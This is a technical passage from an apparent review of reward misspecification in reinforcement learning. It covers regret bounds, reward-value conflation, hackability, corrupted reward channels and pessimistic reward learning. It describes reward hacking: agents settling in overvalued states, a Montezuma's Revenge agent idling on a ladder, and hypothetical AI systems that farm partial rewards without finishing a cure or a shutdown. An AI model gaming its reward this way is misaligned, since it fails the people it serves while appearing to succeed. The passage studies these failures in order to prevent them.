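$$W(u-v)\;\le\;W(u-\lambda v)+|1-\lambda|\;\le\;2\,W(u-\lambda v),$$

because $|1-\lambda|$ is the difference between the ranges of $u$ and $\lambda v$, which can't exceed the range of $u-\lambda v$. The worst-case regret is therefore always between $\tfrac12W(r)\,d$ and $W(r)\,d$.

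In the two-state example with the reward of 1.1 for staying in B, the range under the true reward is 1.0 and $d$ is 0.29, so the worst-case regret must be between 0.15 and 0.29. It is 0.27, and it comes from comparing staying in A with a mixture of 91% staying in B and 9% alternating. Both policies have an average return of 1.0 under $\hat r$, but the mixture's return is only 0.73 under $r$. The exactly trained agent loses 0.2.

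The constants are explicit and don't depend on the environment, but computing $d$ requires finding the best and worst policies for three rewards, one of which is the true reward. Designers who can find the best policy for the true reward can already get the policy they want, so the distance is more useful for proofs and benchmarks than for checking a learned reward before training.

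## How can a reward that looks nearly right lose almost everything?

A perturbed reward can match the true reward in two of three states, differ in the third by only 6% of the largest reward, and still lead the agent to the lowest average return the environment allows. Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which this happens because the designers reward a means as if it were an end.

### Three states

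Their MDP has three states. In the common state the agent receives nothing, and it can either stay or try to move on. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and takes the agent to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. There it can again stay, or it can move to the terminal state, which gives a large reward $M$. From the terminal state it always returns to the common state. ("Terminal" refers to a terminal goal, something valued for its own sake, and not to the end of an episode.)

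Let $p=0.01$ and $M=100$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It collects 99 units of reward every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that stays in the common state averages 0, and one that stays in the instrumental state averages −1, the worst possible.

Now suppose the perturbed reward gives 5 in the instrumental state instead of −1.

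| State | True reward | Perturbed reward | Share of time, best policy | Share of time, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 5 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Terminal | 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0 |

Going round the cycle now earns 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5, so the trained agent stays there. It loses 1.97 per step, the entire range of average return, even though the two rewards have a correlation of 0.999 across the three states.

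### The wrong yardstick

The uniform error is 6, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows a loss of 12. The bound is correct but useless, because no policy can lose more than 1.97. The error is small compared with the largest reward, but about three times the range of average return.

Comparing a reward error with the largest reward is misleading because the agent can rarely collect that reward. No policy spends more than about 1% of its time in the terminal state, so the reward of 100 adds at most 0.98 to the average return. The agent can spend all its time in the instrumental state, so an error in that state's reward can change the average return by the full size of the error.

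A much smaller error can cause the same loss. Suppose the perturbed reward is 1 too low in the common and terminal states and 1 too high in the instrumental state, so the three rewards are −1, 99 and 0. Going round the cycle now averages slightly less than the 0 earned by staying in the instrumental state, so the agent again stays there. The uniform error is 1, so the bound is 2, and the loss is 1.97. The loss nearly reaches the bound, although the error is only 1% of the largest reward.

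That percentage can be as small as we like. With $M=10{,}000$ and $p=0.0001$, the best average return is still about 1, and the same errors of size 1, now 0.01% of the largest reward, still cause a loss of almost 2. Designers therefore need to compare the error with the differences in average return that policies can achieve. The distance based on the range of average return does this, and for the reward of 5 it is 1.79 out of a maximum of 2.

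### Confusing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues chose the instrumental state because people are likely to overrate it. It is unpleasant in itself, but the terminal state is only one step away. If the common state's relative value is set to 0, the instrumental state's is 97.1 and the terminal state's is 99.0.

They say that a reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

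$$a\hat r+b=(1-\kappa)\,r+\kappa\,h,\qquad a>0,\quad 0<\kappa\le1.$$

Here $h$ is the optimal relative value function, and $\kappa$ is the degree of conflation. The definition assumes that $h$ is not a rescaled and shifted copy of $r$. Rewards depend only on the state.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any minimum degree $\kappa_0>0$, however small. If $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to at least that degree, then for large enough $M$ and small enough $p$, every policy optimal under $\hat r$ has an average true return of −1. The proof uses $p<\kappa_0/3$ and $M>9/\kappa_0^2$, which is stricter than necessary. When $M$ is large and $p$ is small, the agent gets stuck once $\kappa$ exceeds roughly $p+1/M$, which is 2% for $p=0.01$ and $M=100$. A degree of 6% gives the instrumental state a reward of about 5, as in the table.

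The general bound on the loss shows why so little conflation is needed. Dividing the mixture by $1-\kappa$ leaves the true reward plus $\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}h$, so for $\kappa<1$

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\operatorname{span}(h).$$

The span is 99 in the example, so a degree of 2% already allows a loss of about 2.

Adding value to the reward resembles potential-based shaping, but shaping adds a change in value, whereas conflation adds the value itself at every step. Using the optimal advantage as the reward may be a safer way to give an agent information about value. The optimal advantage of an action is its optimal action value minus the value of the state, which equals the true reward plus harmless shaping and a constant. In the three-state example, the advantage is 0 for moving on, −0.97 for staying in the common state and −1.97 for staying in the instrumental state,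 so an agent that maximises it behaves correctly. The terminal reward of 100 also disappears, so the largest number left is the range of average return, which is the right scale for judging errors. Knox and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, note that using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies. They also found that agents in episodic environments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

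### Learning the wrong thing from human choices

Conflation can arise without anyone writing down a bad reward. A common way to learn a reward is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that the probability of a choice depends on the difference in total reward between the two stretches. But people also consider where each stretch leads. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither stretch reaches the treasure, the method predicts that people will be indifferent, but a person would probably choose the one that moves closer.

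Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging a stretch by its rewards plus the relative value $h$ of its last state. Their Theorem 2 covers comparisons between two single steps that start in the same state. If data is unlimited and chains of such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals $h$ plus a constant. The degree of conflation is then 1, and the method has learned nothing about which states are good in themselves.

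Both steps start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. The method treats this difference as a difference in reward, and the best fit reproduces it exactly. The chains of comparisons extend the match to every pair of states.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. An agent trained on the learned reward has an average true return of −1 for every $p$ between 0 and 1, provided that

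$$M>\frac{1+p+p^2}{1-p^2}.$$

For $p=0.01$, any terminal reward above 1.02 is enough, so $M$ need not be extreme when the conflation is complete. With longer stretches of behaviour, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value instead. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment follows in that case too, but Theorem 3 covers only single steps.

One remedy is to change the model of how choices are made. Van Roy describes a version that includes the value of the last state and learns the reward and the value separately from the same data.

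### Which environments are sensitive?

The two-state example is immune to this problem. State A has both the higher reward for staying and the higher relative value, so an agent trained on any mixture of the two stays in A. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their own example so sensitive:

- some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them frequently;
- some states offer high value and the agent can visit them frequently, but their reward is well below average.

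They have not proved that these properties lead to severe misalignment in general. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of $r$ and $h$.

A real case with a similar structure comes from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Getting the key completes the level and ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

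The other examples are hypothetical. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, first briefly and then for longer. An AI therapist whose learned reward includes credit for each brief success may keep producing brief successes instead of a cure, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and its learned reward also includes credit for steps towards shutdown, the system may collect the most reward by repeating those steps and never finishing.

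### Can a different reward be completely safe?

One response to these failures is to look for a reward that is simpler than the true one but can never mislead the agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, shows that such a reward rarely exists. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the return under one never lowers it under the other.

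Their main theorem is that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The theorem applies to finite MDPs with at least two actions in which every state is reachable.

This happens because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, its occupancy measure can be changed slightly in any direction that the balance equations allow. Some small change will then raise one return and lower the other, unless both returns increase fastest in the same direction or one return is the same for every policy. Skalse and colleagues prove this for discounted returns, but the same argument works for average return if some policy leads from any state to any other.

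The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

The result counts every reversal, however little it lowers average return. In the two-state example, changing the reward for staying in B from 0.8 to 0.801 makes the pair hackable, but a reversal can then lower average return by at most 0.001, the span of the error. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. They suggest counting only reversals above a certain size, or weighting each by how likely training is to produce it.

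For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has an unhackable, non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently, as long as at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures. One way to find such a partner is to change the reward gradually until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. In the two-state example, this happens when the reward for staying in B reaches 1.0.

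An agent can still lose return when its reward is unhackable. At that tie the agent may choose B and lose 0.2, because the definition allows a perturbed reward to rate two options equally when their true rewards differ. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any true reward, but an agent trained on it may do anything.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms to show how hard it is to simplify a reward. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although the robot may leave the kitchen dirty. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3, equal reward is hackable, because the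 robot prefers cleaning the two less valuable rooms, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the most valuable room alone.

### Leaving something out

Leaving a room out of the cleaning robot's reward loses at most the value of that room. The loss can be far larger when neglecting one thing frees up resources for another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model of resource allocation rather than an MDP. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the human's utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can be together, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gradually improves a proxy, a function that increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

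If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the robot could otherwise lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Whether this is disastrous depends on the utility and the constraint. Take two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with the constraint $x+y\le0$, and let the proxy be $x$ alone. If utility is $x+y$, the robot trades one attribute for the other at no loss. Now suppose utility is $-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$, so that each unit of an attribute matters more the scarcer that attribute is. The best achievable utility is −2, at $x=y=0$. If neither attribute can fall below −3, the robot pushes $y$ to −3 and $x$ to 3, and utility falls to about −20. If the limit is −10, utility falls to about −22,000.

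Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that which case applies depends on whether, for every level $u$, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for every proxy of this kind and every $u$, however low, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends up no higher than $u$. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. When utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, diminishing returns are enough for the condition to hold.

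This result requires both the falling floor and the unlimited utility. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an omission can reduce the return by at most 1 per step. The $2\varepsilon$ bound also still holds, because the error in the state the robot reaches is at least as large as the loss.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation sets each attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of only the first two, maximising it sets each of those to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a utility of about 14.1. The loss is limited to 29% because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

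One way to avoid the loss is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy gives the correct utility at those levels, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to enforce when nobody can list the omitted attributes.

The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the human can react. It does help if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly, and always works on the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. At each interval, the human picks the attributes with the highest and lowest yield, and the robot trades one for the other while keeping the rest fixed. These guarantees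 also assume that utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

### When the reward signal itself is corrupt

An agent can receive the wrong reward even when its designers specified the reward correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward there. All their examples violate an assumption they considered making, that the observed reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. In the shower, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward may be 0.

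An agent's average regret is the true reward it loses per step over a long run, and its worst-case regret is the average regret in the worst environment it might face. With no restriction on the true reward or the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This is because, for any true reward $r$, the corruption can be chosen so that $r$ and its reverse, $1-r$, produce the same observations. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the full range of return, so at least one of them is half that range or more.

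Restricting the corruption to a few states does not prevent large losses either. Everitt and colleagues allow at most $q$ corrupt states and assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them, and choose from many rewarding ones. Even so, for any $q$ above 1 there are sets of such environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward has a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the worst-case regret is 0.99 per step.

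An agent that knows about the corruption and maximises expected true reward does equally badly for almost any prior beliefs. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best given its observations. But another environment in the set produces the same observations, and there that state has the lowest true reward while some other state has a true reward of 1.

Everitt and colleagues recover a guarantee by letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other locations. For instance, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, and that at most $q$ locations are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a location known to be safe or from more than $2q$ locations, where the majority must be right.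 Its average regret then tends to zero. With one corrupt location, three locations are enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only from that state, so the theorem applies only if there is no corruption. These assumptions about corruption suit faulty sensors better than a person whose judgements are systematically wrong.

Without extra information, the agent can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent, an idea from Taylor, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $c$, and stays there. In the easy environments above, at least a share $1-c$ of the states pass this test. If a fraction $f$ of all states is corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $f/(1-c)$, and any other choice gives a true reward of at least $c$. The best threshold is $c=1-\sqrt f$, which gives

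$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;1-\big(1-\sqrt f\big)^2.$$

The bound on lost reward is 0.06 per step if 0.1% of states are corrupt, and 0.19 if 1% are. The guarantee depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues extend it to problems in which the agent can't stay in one place, but that version has to evaluate every stationary policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

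Choosing actions at random does not give the same protection. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that usually picks the best-looking action and occasionally a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states with equal probability, which halves the regret.

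## What if the reward is accurate only on average over the training data?

Designers who learn a reward from data can measure its average error on state-action pairs like those in the data, but they can rarely bound its error at every pair. The average error still bounds the lost return, but that bound depends on how often the data include the pairs that the best policy and the trained policy visit.

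### From average error to loss

Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the training data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The root mean squared error of the learned reward is

$$\varepsilon_\nu=\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)^2}.$$

The average perturbation that a policy meets is a sum weighted by $\mu_\pi$, not by $\nu$. To switch weights, multiply and divide by $\nu$, then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an average of products to the product of the two root mean squares:

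$$|\rho_\delta(\pi)|=\Big|\sum_{s,a}\nu\,\frac{\mu_\pi}{\nu}\,\delta\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon_\nu\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi^2}{\nu}}=\varepsilon_\nu\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\nu)}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero if the policy visits all pairs in the same proportions as the data, and infinite if it visits a pair missing from the data. If the policy spends all its time at one pair, $1+\chi^2$ equals one divided by that pair's share of the data.

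By the three-term decomposition, the loss is at most $\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star)$, so

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon_\nu\Big[\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\hat\pi}\,\|\,\nu)}+\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\pi^\star}\,\|\,\nu)}\Big].$$

The data therefore have to cover both policies. Designers can often cover a good policy by including expert demonstrations. The trained policy is harder to cover, because nobody knows which states it will visit until training on the learned reward is over.

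In the two-state example with the bonus of 0.3 for staying in B, suppose 97% of the data come from staying in A and 1% from each of the other three state-action pairs. Then $\varepsilon_\nu=0.03$. The trained policy stays in B, where $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}=10$, so its term in the bound is $10\times 0.03=0.3$, which is exactly the average perturbation under that policy. The term for the best policy is 0.03, so the bound is 0.33, while the actual loss is 0.2.

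A constant error is harmless, so we can subtract the average of $\delta$ over the data before applying the inequality. This replaces $\varepsilon_\nu$ with the standard deviation of $\delta$ and $1+\chi^2$ with $\chi^2$, which lowers the bound in the example to 0.302.

### One pair in a million

Suppose a learned reward is exact except at one pair, which makes up one millionth of the data and where the true reward is 0 but the learned reward is 1. The mean squared error is only 0.000001, so $\varepsilon_\nu$ is 0.001. But if the agent can stay at that pair and the best return available elsewhere is 0.99 per step, it will stay there and lose 0.99 per step. The bound is consistent with this loss, because $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is 1,000 for a policy that stays at the pair, and $0.001\times1000=1$.

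Testing the reward on fresh data from the same source probably won't reveal the problem, because a test set of 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of not including the pair. Demski had this situation in mind when he objected to uniform bounds.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that treats overestimates and underestimates separately. Their Theorem 1 covers any decision-maker who maximises a "proxy objective" instead of the true one. For average return it becomes

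$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big\{\big[\rho_r(\pi^\star)-\rho_r(\pi)\big]-\rho_\delta(\pi)\Big\}+\max_\pi\rho_\delta(\pi).$$

This follows from the three-term decomposition with any policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^\star$. The decomposition holds for every $\pi$, so we can take the minimum over $\pi$, and $\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)$ is at most the maximum in the last term.

The first term is small if the learned reward does not undervalue at least one good policy by much. The second is small only if it does not overvalue any policy by much. In the example with the bonus, the first term is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$ and the second is 0.3, so the bound equals the loss of 0.2. In general the bound is exact when the trained policy is the most overvalued one. (Buckman and colleagues demonstrate tightness with two options worth 0 and 1 that the proxy rates equally at 1. The bound is then 1, which is the loss if the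 agent breaks the tie in favour of the worse option, though their text has it choose the better one.)

Adding a third state, C, that also gives a reward of 1.0 for staying shows the asymmetry. If the learned reward undervalues A by 0.3, the agent goes to C and loses nothing. But the agent goes to B and loses 0.2 if the learned reward overvalues B by 0.3, even if more states like C are added.

Reward estimates that are right on average can still lead an agent to choose badly when it has many options. Suppose one of 1,000 options is worth 0.7 and the rest are worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate among the 999 worse options averages about 0.82, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate chooses a worse one nearly nine times in ten. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

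Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them. Their experiments in a gridworld and four simplified Atari games fit this argument. An agent that trusted its data without allowing for error did well when the data came from random behaviour, but poorly when they came from a near-optimal policy, because such data rarely show what happens after a mistake.

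### Optimising a lower estimate

Pessimism removes the need to cover the trained policy. Let $\underline r$ be an estimate that never exceeds the true reward at any pair, and let $\hat\pi$ now be the policy with the best average return under $\underline r$. Then

$$\rho_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\rho_{\underline r}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\rho_{\underline r}(\pi^\star)=\rho_r(\pi^\star)-\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi^\star}(s,a)\big[r(s,a)-\underline r(s,a)\big].$$

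The first step holds because $\underline r$ is never too high, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\underline r$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi^\star}(s,a)\big[r(s,a)-\underline r(s,a)\big].$$

The loss is at most the average underestimate along the best policy. The bound doesn't depend on how badly $\underline r$ underestimates pairs the best policy never visits. The first inequality also shows that the agent's score under $\underline r$ is a lower bound on its true return, which gives designers a guarantee they can check.

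With enough samples of a pair, designers can subtract a safety margin from the average observed reward to get a lower estimate. Suppose staying in A always gives a reward of 1.0, while staying in B gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The data contain 10,000 samples of staying in A but only four of staying in B. There is an 18% chance that at least three of those four give 2. If exactly three do, their average is 1.5, and an agent that treats this as the true average moves to B and loses an average of 0.2 per step.

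Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can be from the true mean, gives margins that hold for all four pairs at once with 95% confidence. For rewards between 0 and 2, the margin is 0.03 for staying in A and 1.59 for staying in B. The lower estimates are 0.97 for A and 0 for B (rewards can't be negative), so the agent stays in A. The underestimate along the best policy is at most twice the margin there, or 0.064. This is less than the gap of 0.2 to the next-best policy, so the loss must be zero.

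Buckman and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted returns that also allows for errors in the estimated transitions. Let $u(\pi)$ be a valid bound on the error in the estimated return of $\pi$, and let the agent subtract a fraction $w$ of its uncertainty. Then

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\min_\pi\Big\{\text{shortfall of }\pi+(1+w)\,u(\pi)\Big\}+(1-w)\max_\pi u(\pi),$$

where the shortfall is how far the true return of $\pi$ is below the best. If the uncertainty is 0.05 for the best policy and 0.9 for the least certain one, the bound is at most 0.95 without pessimism, 0.525 with $w=0.5$ and 0.1 with $w=1$. Buckman and colleagues write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. That may be true in practice, where uncertainty estimates are often too large, but the bound itself never increases with $w$, because $u(\pi)$ is at most the maximum.

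### The price of a valid lower estimate

The guarantee requires that $\underline r$ not exceed the true reward at any pair the agent might choose. If it is too high at even one pair, the agent may settle there, and the loss can grow by the full size of the overestimate.

Sample counts can measure uncertainty when each state-action pair has its own entry in a table. A neural network changes its estimate for one state when it trains on others, so counts don't measure its uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only valid uncertainty bound for neural networks was the trivial one, which allows the largest possible error. With that bound, pessimism reduces to penalising the agent for departing from the policy that collected the data.

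A lower estimate of each policy's return is enough if designers can't get one for each pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, $\rho_{\hat r}(\pi)-\varepsilon_\nu\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu)}$ never exceeds the true return of $\pi$. An agent that maximises it loses at most

$$2\,\varepsilon_\nu\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_{\pi^\star}\,\|\,\nu)}.$$

To set the penalty, designers need the data distribution and an upper limit on $\varepsilon_\nu$. Suppose a test set of 100,000 samples with noise-free labels shows no errors, and no error can exceed 1. At 95% confidence, the mean squared error could still be about 0.00003, so the limit on $\varepsilon_\nu$ is 0.0055. The penalty for staying at a pair that makes up one millionth of the data is then 5.5, which is enough to keep the agent away. If the best policy stays at a pair that makes up a quarter of the data, the bound on the loss is only 0.022.

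Pessimism can also cause a loss that a less careful agent would avoid. If the data in the previous example instead contain four samples of staying in A and 10,000 of staying in B, the lower estimate is 0 for A and about 0.77 for B. The pessimistic agent stays in B and loses 0.2. An agent that uses the averages directly almost certainly chooses A.

### Fitting ratings or differences between ratings

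Much of the data for language models consists of prompts with several rated responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting as a one-step problem, in which the agent's response to one prompt does not affect the next prompt, so the loss per prompt is a loss per step. The responses in the data come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

They measure coverage of a deterministic policy by

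$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which averages, over prompts $x$, one divided by the probability that the reference gives the response $\pi$ would choose. For such a policy, $C(\pi)-1$ is exactly the $\chi^2$ divergence. An error shared by all responses to a prompt can't change which one the agent picks, so Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average error over the reference policy's responses. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be a bound on the root mean square of what remains. A pessimistic agent then loses at most

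$$2\,\varepsilon_c\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)-1}.$$

For an agent that picks the response with the highest learned reward, the bound replaces $C(\pi^\star)$ with a worst-case value, computed for each prompt from the rarest response that any candidate reward function would rank first. If the reference gives the best response with probability 0.1 and the rarest such response with probability 0.0001, then with $\varepsilon_c=0.01$ the bound is 0.06 for the pessimistic agent and 2.0 for the agent that picks the highest learned reward.

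How the reward is fitted affects $\varepsilon_c$. Pointwise fitting matches the ratings themselves, while pairwise fitting matches the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is one of the candidate functions plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the differences, but it can distort a pointwise fit.

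They prove this with an example that has two equally likely prompts and two responses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first response earns 0.125 more than the second on both prompts, and both responses earn 0.75 more on the first prompt than on the second. The reference picks the first response 25% of the time on the first prompt and 75% on the second, so the better response appears mostly on the prompt with lower rewards. Its average reward is 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the worse response.

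One candidate function has the correct difference between the responses, and the other gives each response its average rating. The second has the lower mean squared error, 0.11 compared with 0.28. As the number of prompts grows, pointwise fitting becomes almost certain to select the second function, and the agent then loses 0.125 on every prompt. With at least two responses to each of 20 prompts, pairwise fitting selects the first function with a probability above 99.99%.

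Pairwise fitting can do worse than pointwise fitting when the data rarely include the responses that matter together under the same prompt. The differences then provide little information, but comparing ratings across prompts may still show which response is better. Lee and colleagues simulated a case where such pairings were rare. Pointwise fitting had slightly lower losses when there was no prompt-only term, and pairwise fitting had lower losses once that term was large enough. They also tested both methods on responses from a small language model, using three existing reward models as the true reward. With 512 rated responses per prompt, pairwise fitting reduced the loss by 10% to 24%.

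### A limit for every learner

The pairwise method works well because the assumption confines the candidates' errors to a harmless term. Without that assumption, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every way of learning a policy from the data, including pessimistic ones. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ be the smallest mean squared error that any candidate function achieves (they write $\varepsilon$, but it is a squared average, not the uniform error). More data can't reduce it. Let $C$ be a limit on how poor the coverage can be, so that no policy's $C(\pi)$ exceeds it. They construct problems in which, for any learner, some true reward makes the expected loss at least

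$$\frac1{48}\left[\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}+R\,\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\,\right].$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions and $N$ is the number of ratings. Only the second term, the statistical error, shrinks as $N$ grows. The upper bound for pessimism with pointwise fitting has the same two terms, up to constants, provided the number of responses per prompt stays bounded.

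In the construction, each prompt has two responses, and the reference gives one of them with probability $1/C$. On prompts with total probability $1/2$, every candidate rates the two responses equally, but the rarer one's true reward is higher or lower by $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$. The direction varies by prompt, and there are so many prompts that the data contain little information about any one of them.

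For $C=100$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}=0.0001$, the best candidate has a root mean squared error of 0.01, but its error on those rare responses is 0.14. The learner has to guess, and the proof gives an expected loss of at least 0.018 from this source alone. Avoiding the rare response everywhere loses 0.07 per prompt if the rare response is always the better one. The upper bound for a pessimistic agent with unlimited data is 0.28, which is about 16 times the lower bound, though both scale in the same way.

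The result is consistent with the $2\varepsilon$ bound because the uniform error here is 0.14. A small average error can coexist with an error that is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt C$, and no learner can recover the information missing from the average. The theorem describes a worst case in which the number of prompts grows with the amount of data, so it doesn't rule out better results on a fixed problem.

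### Reward models learned from preferences

Lee and colleagues analyse numerical ratings. They leave to future work the usual method for learning from preferences, which fits the probability that a person chooses one response over another. The first lesson probably applies to preferences too. Comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's responses seldom include the ones it rarely gives, so high accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that the reward is accurate on the responses a trained agent might find.

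When the reward is learned from preferences, a small error in the predicted probability of a choice can also correspond to a large error in reward. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the first option is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first option's reward minus the second's. If people choose the better option 99.3% of the time, $d$ is 5.0. A model that predicts 98.3% puts $d$ at 4.1, so an error of one percentage point in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.9 in the reward difference. Near an even split, an error of one percentage point corresponds to an error of only 0.04.

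Coverage is also extremely poor for any policy that puts all its probability on one long response. If the reference gives each of 100 successive words a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The coverage term would then stay under 1 only if the learned reward's root mean squared error were below about $10^{-15}$. By contrast, a policy that picks at random from the best 1% of the reference's responses to each prompt has a $\chi^2$ divergence of only 99.

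Designers can also collect new preferences where the trained policy goes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and call it overly optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward everywhere. They attribute most of the examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking to such errors. For such a reward, the undervaluation term can't be positive, so the loss is at most $\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)$, the average overestimate along the trained policy.

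Their method trains an agent on the current reward, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, learns a correction to add to the reward, and then repeats these steps. When people reject behaviour that the original reward ranked higher, the method tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one. In the two-state example with the bonus, it would reduce the reward for staying in B. Raising the reward for staying in A would also change the agent's choice, but would introduce a new overestimate.

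On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method needed far fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch. Their theorem covers a variant with extra exploration, in small problems where the true return is a linear function of known features. Outside that setting, lowering one overestimate may lead the agent to another overvalued behaviour, and the method could need as many rounds as there are such behaviours.

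## Does staying close to a known policy limit the loss?

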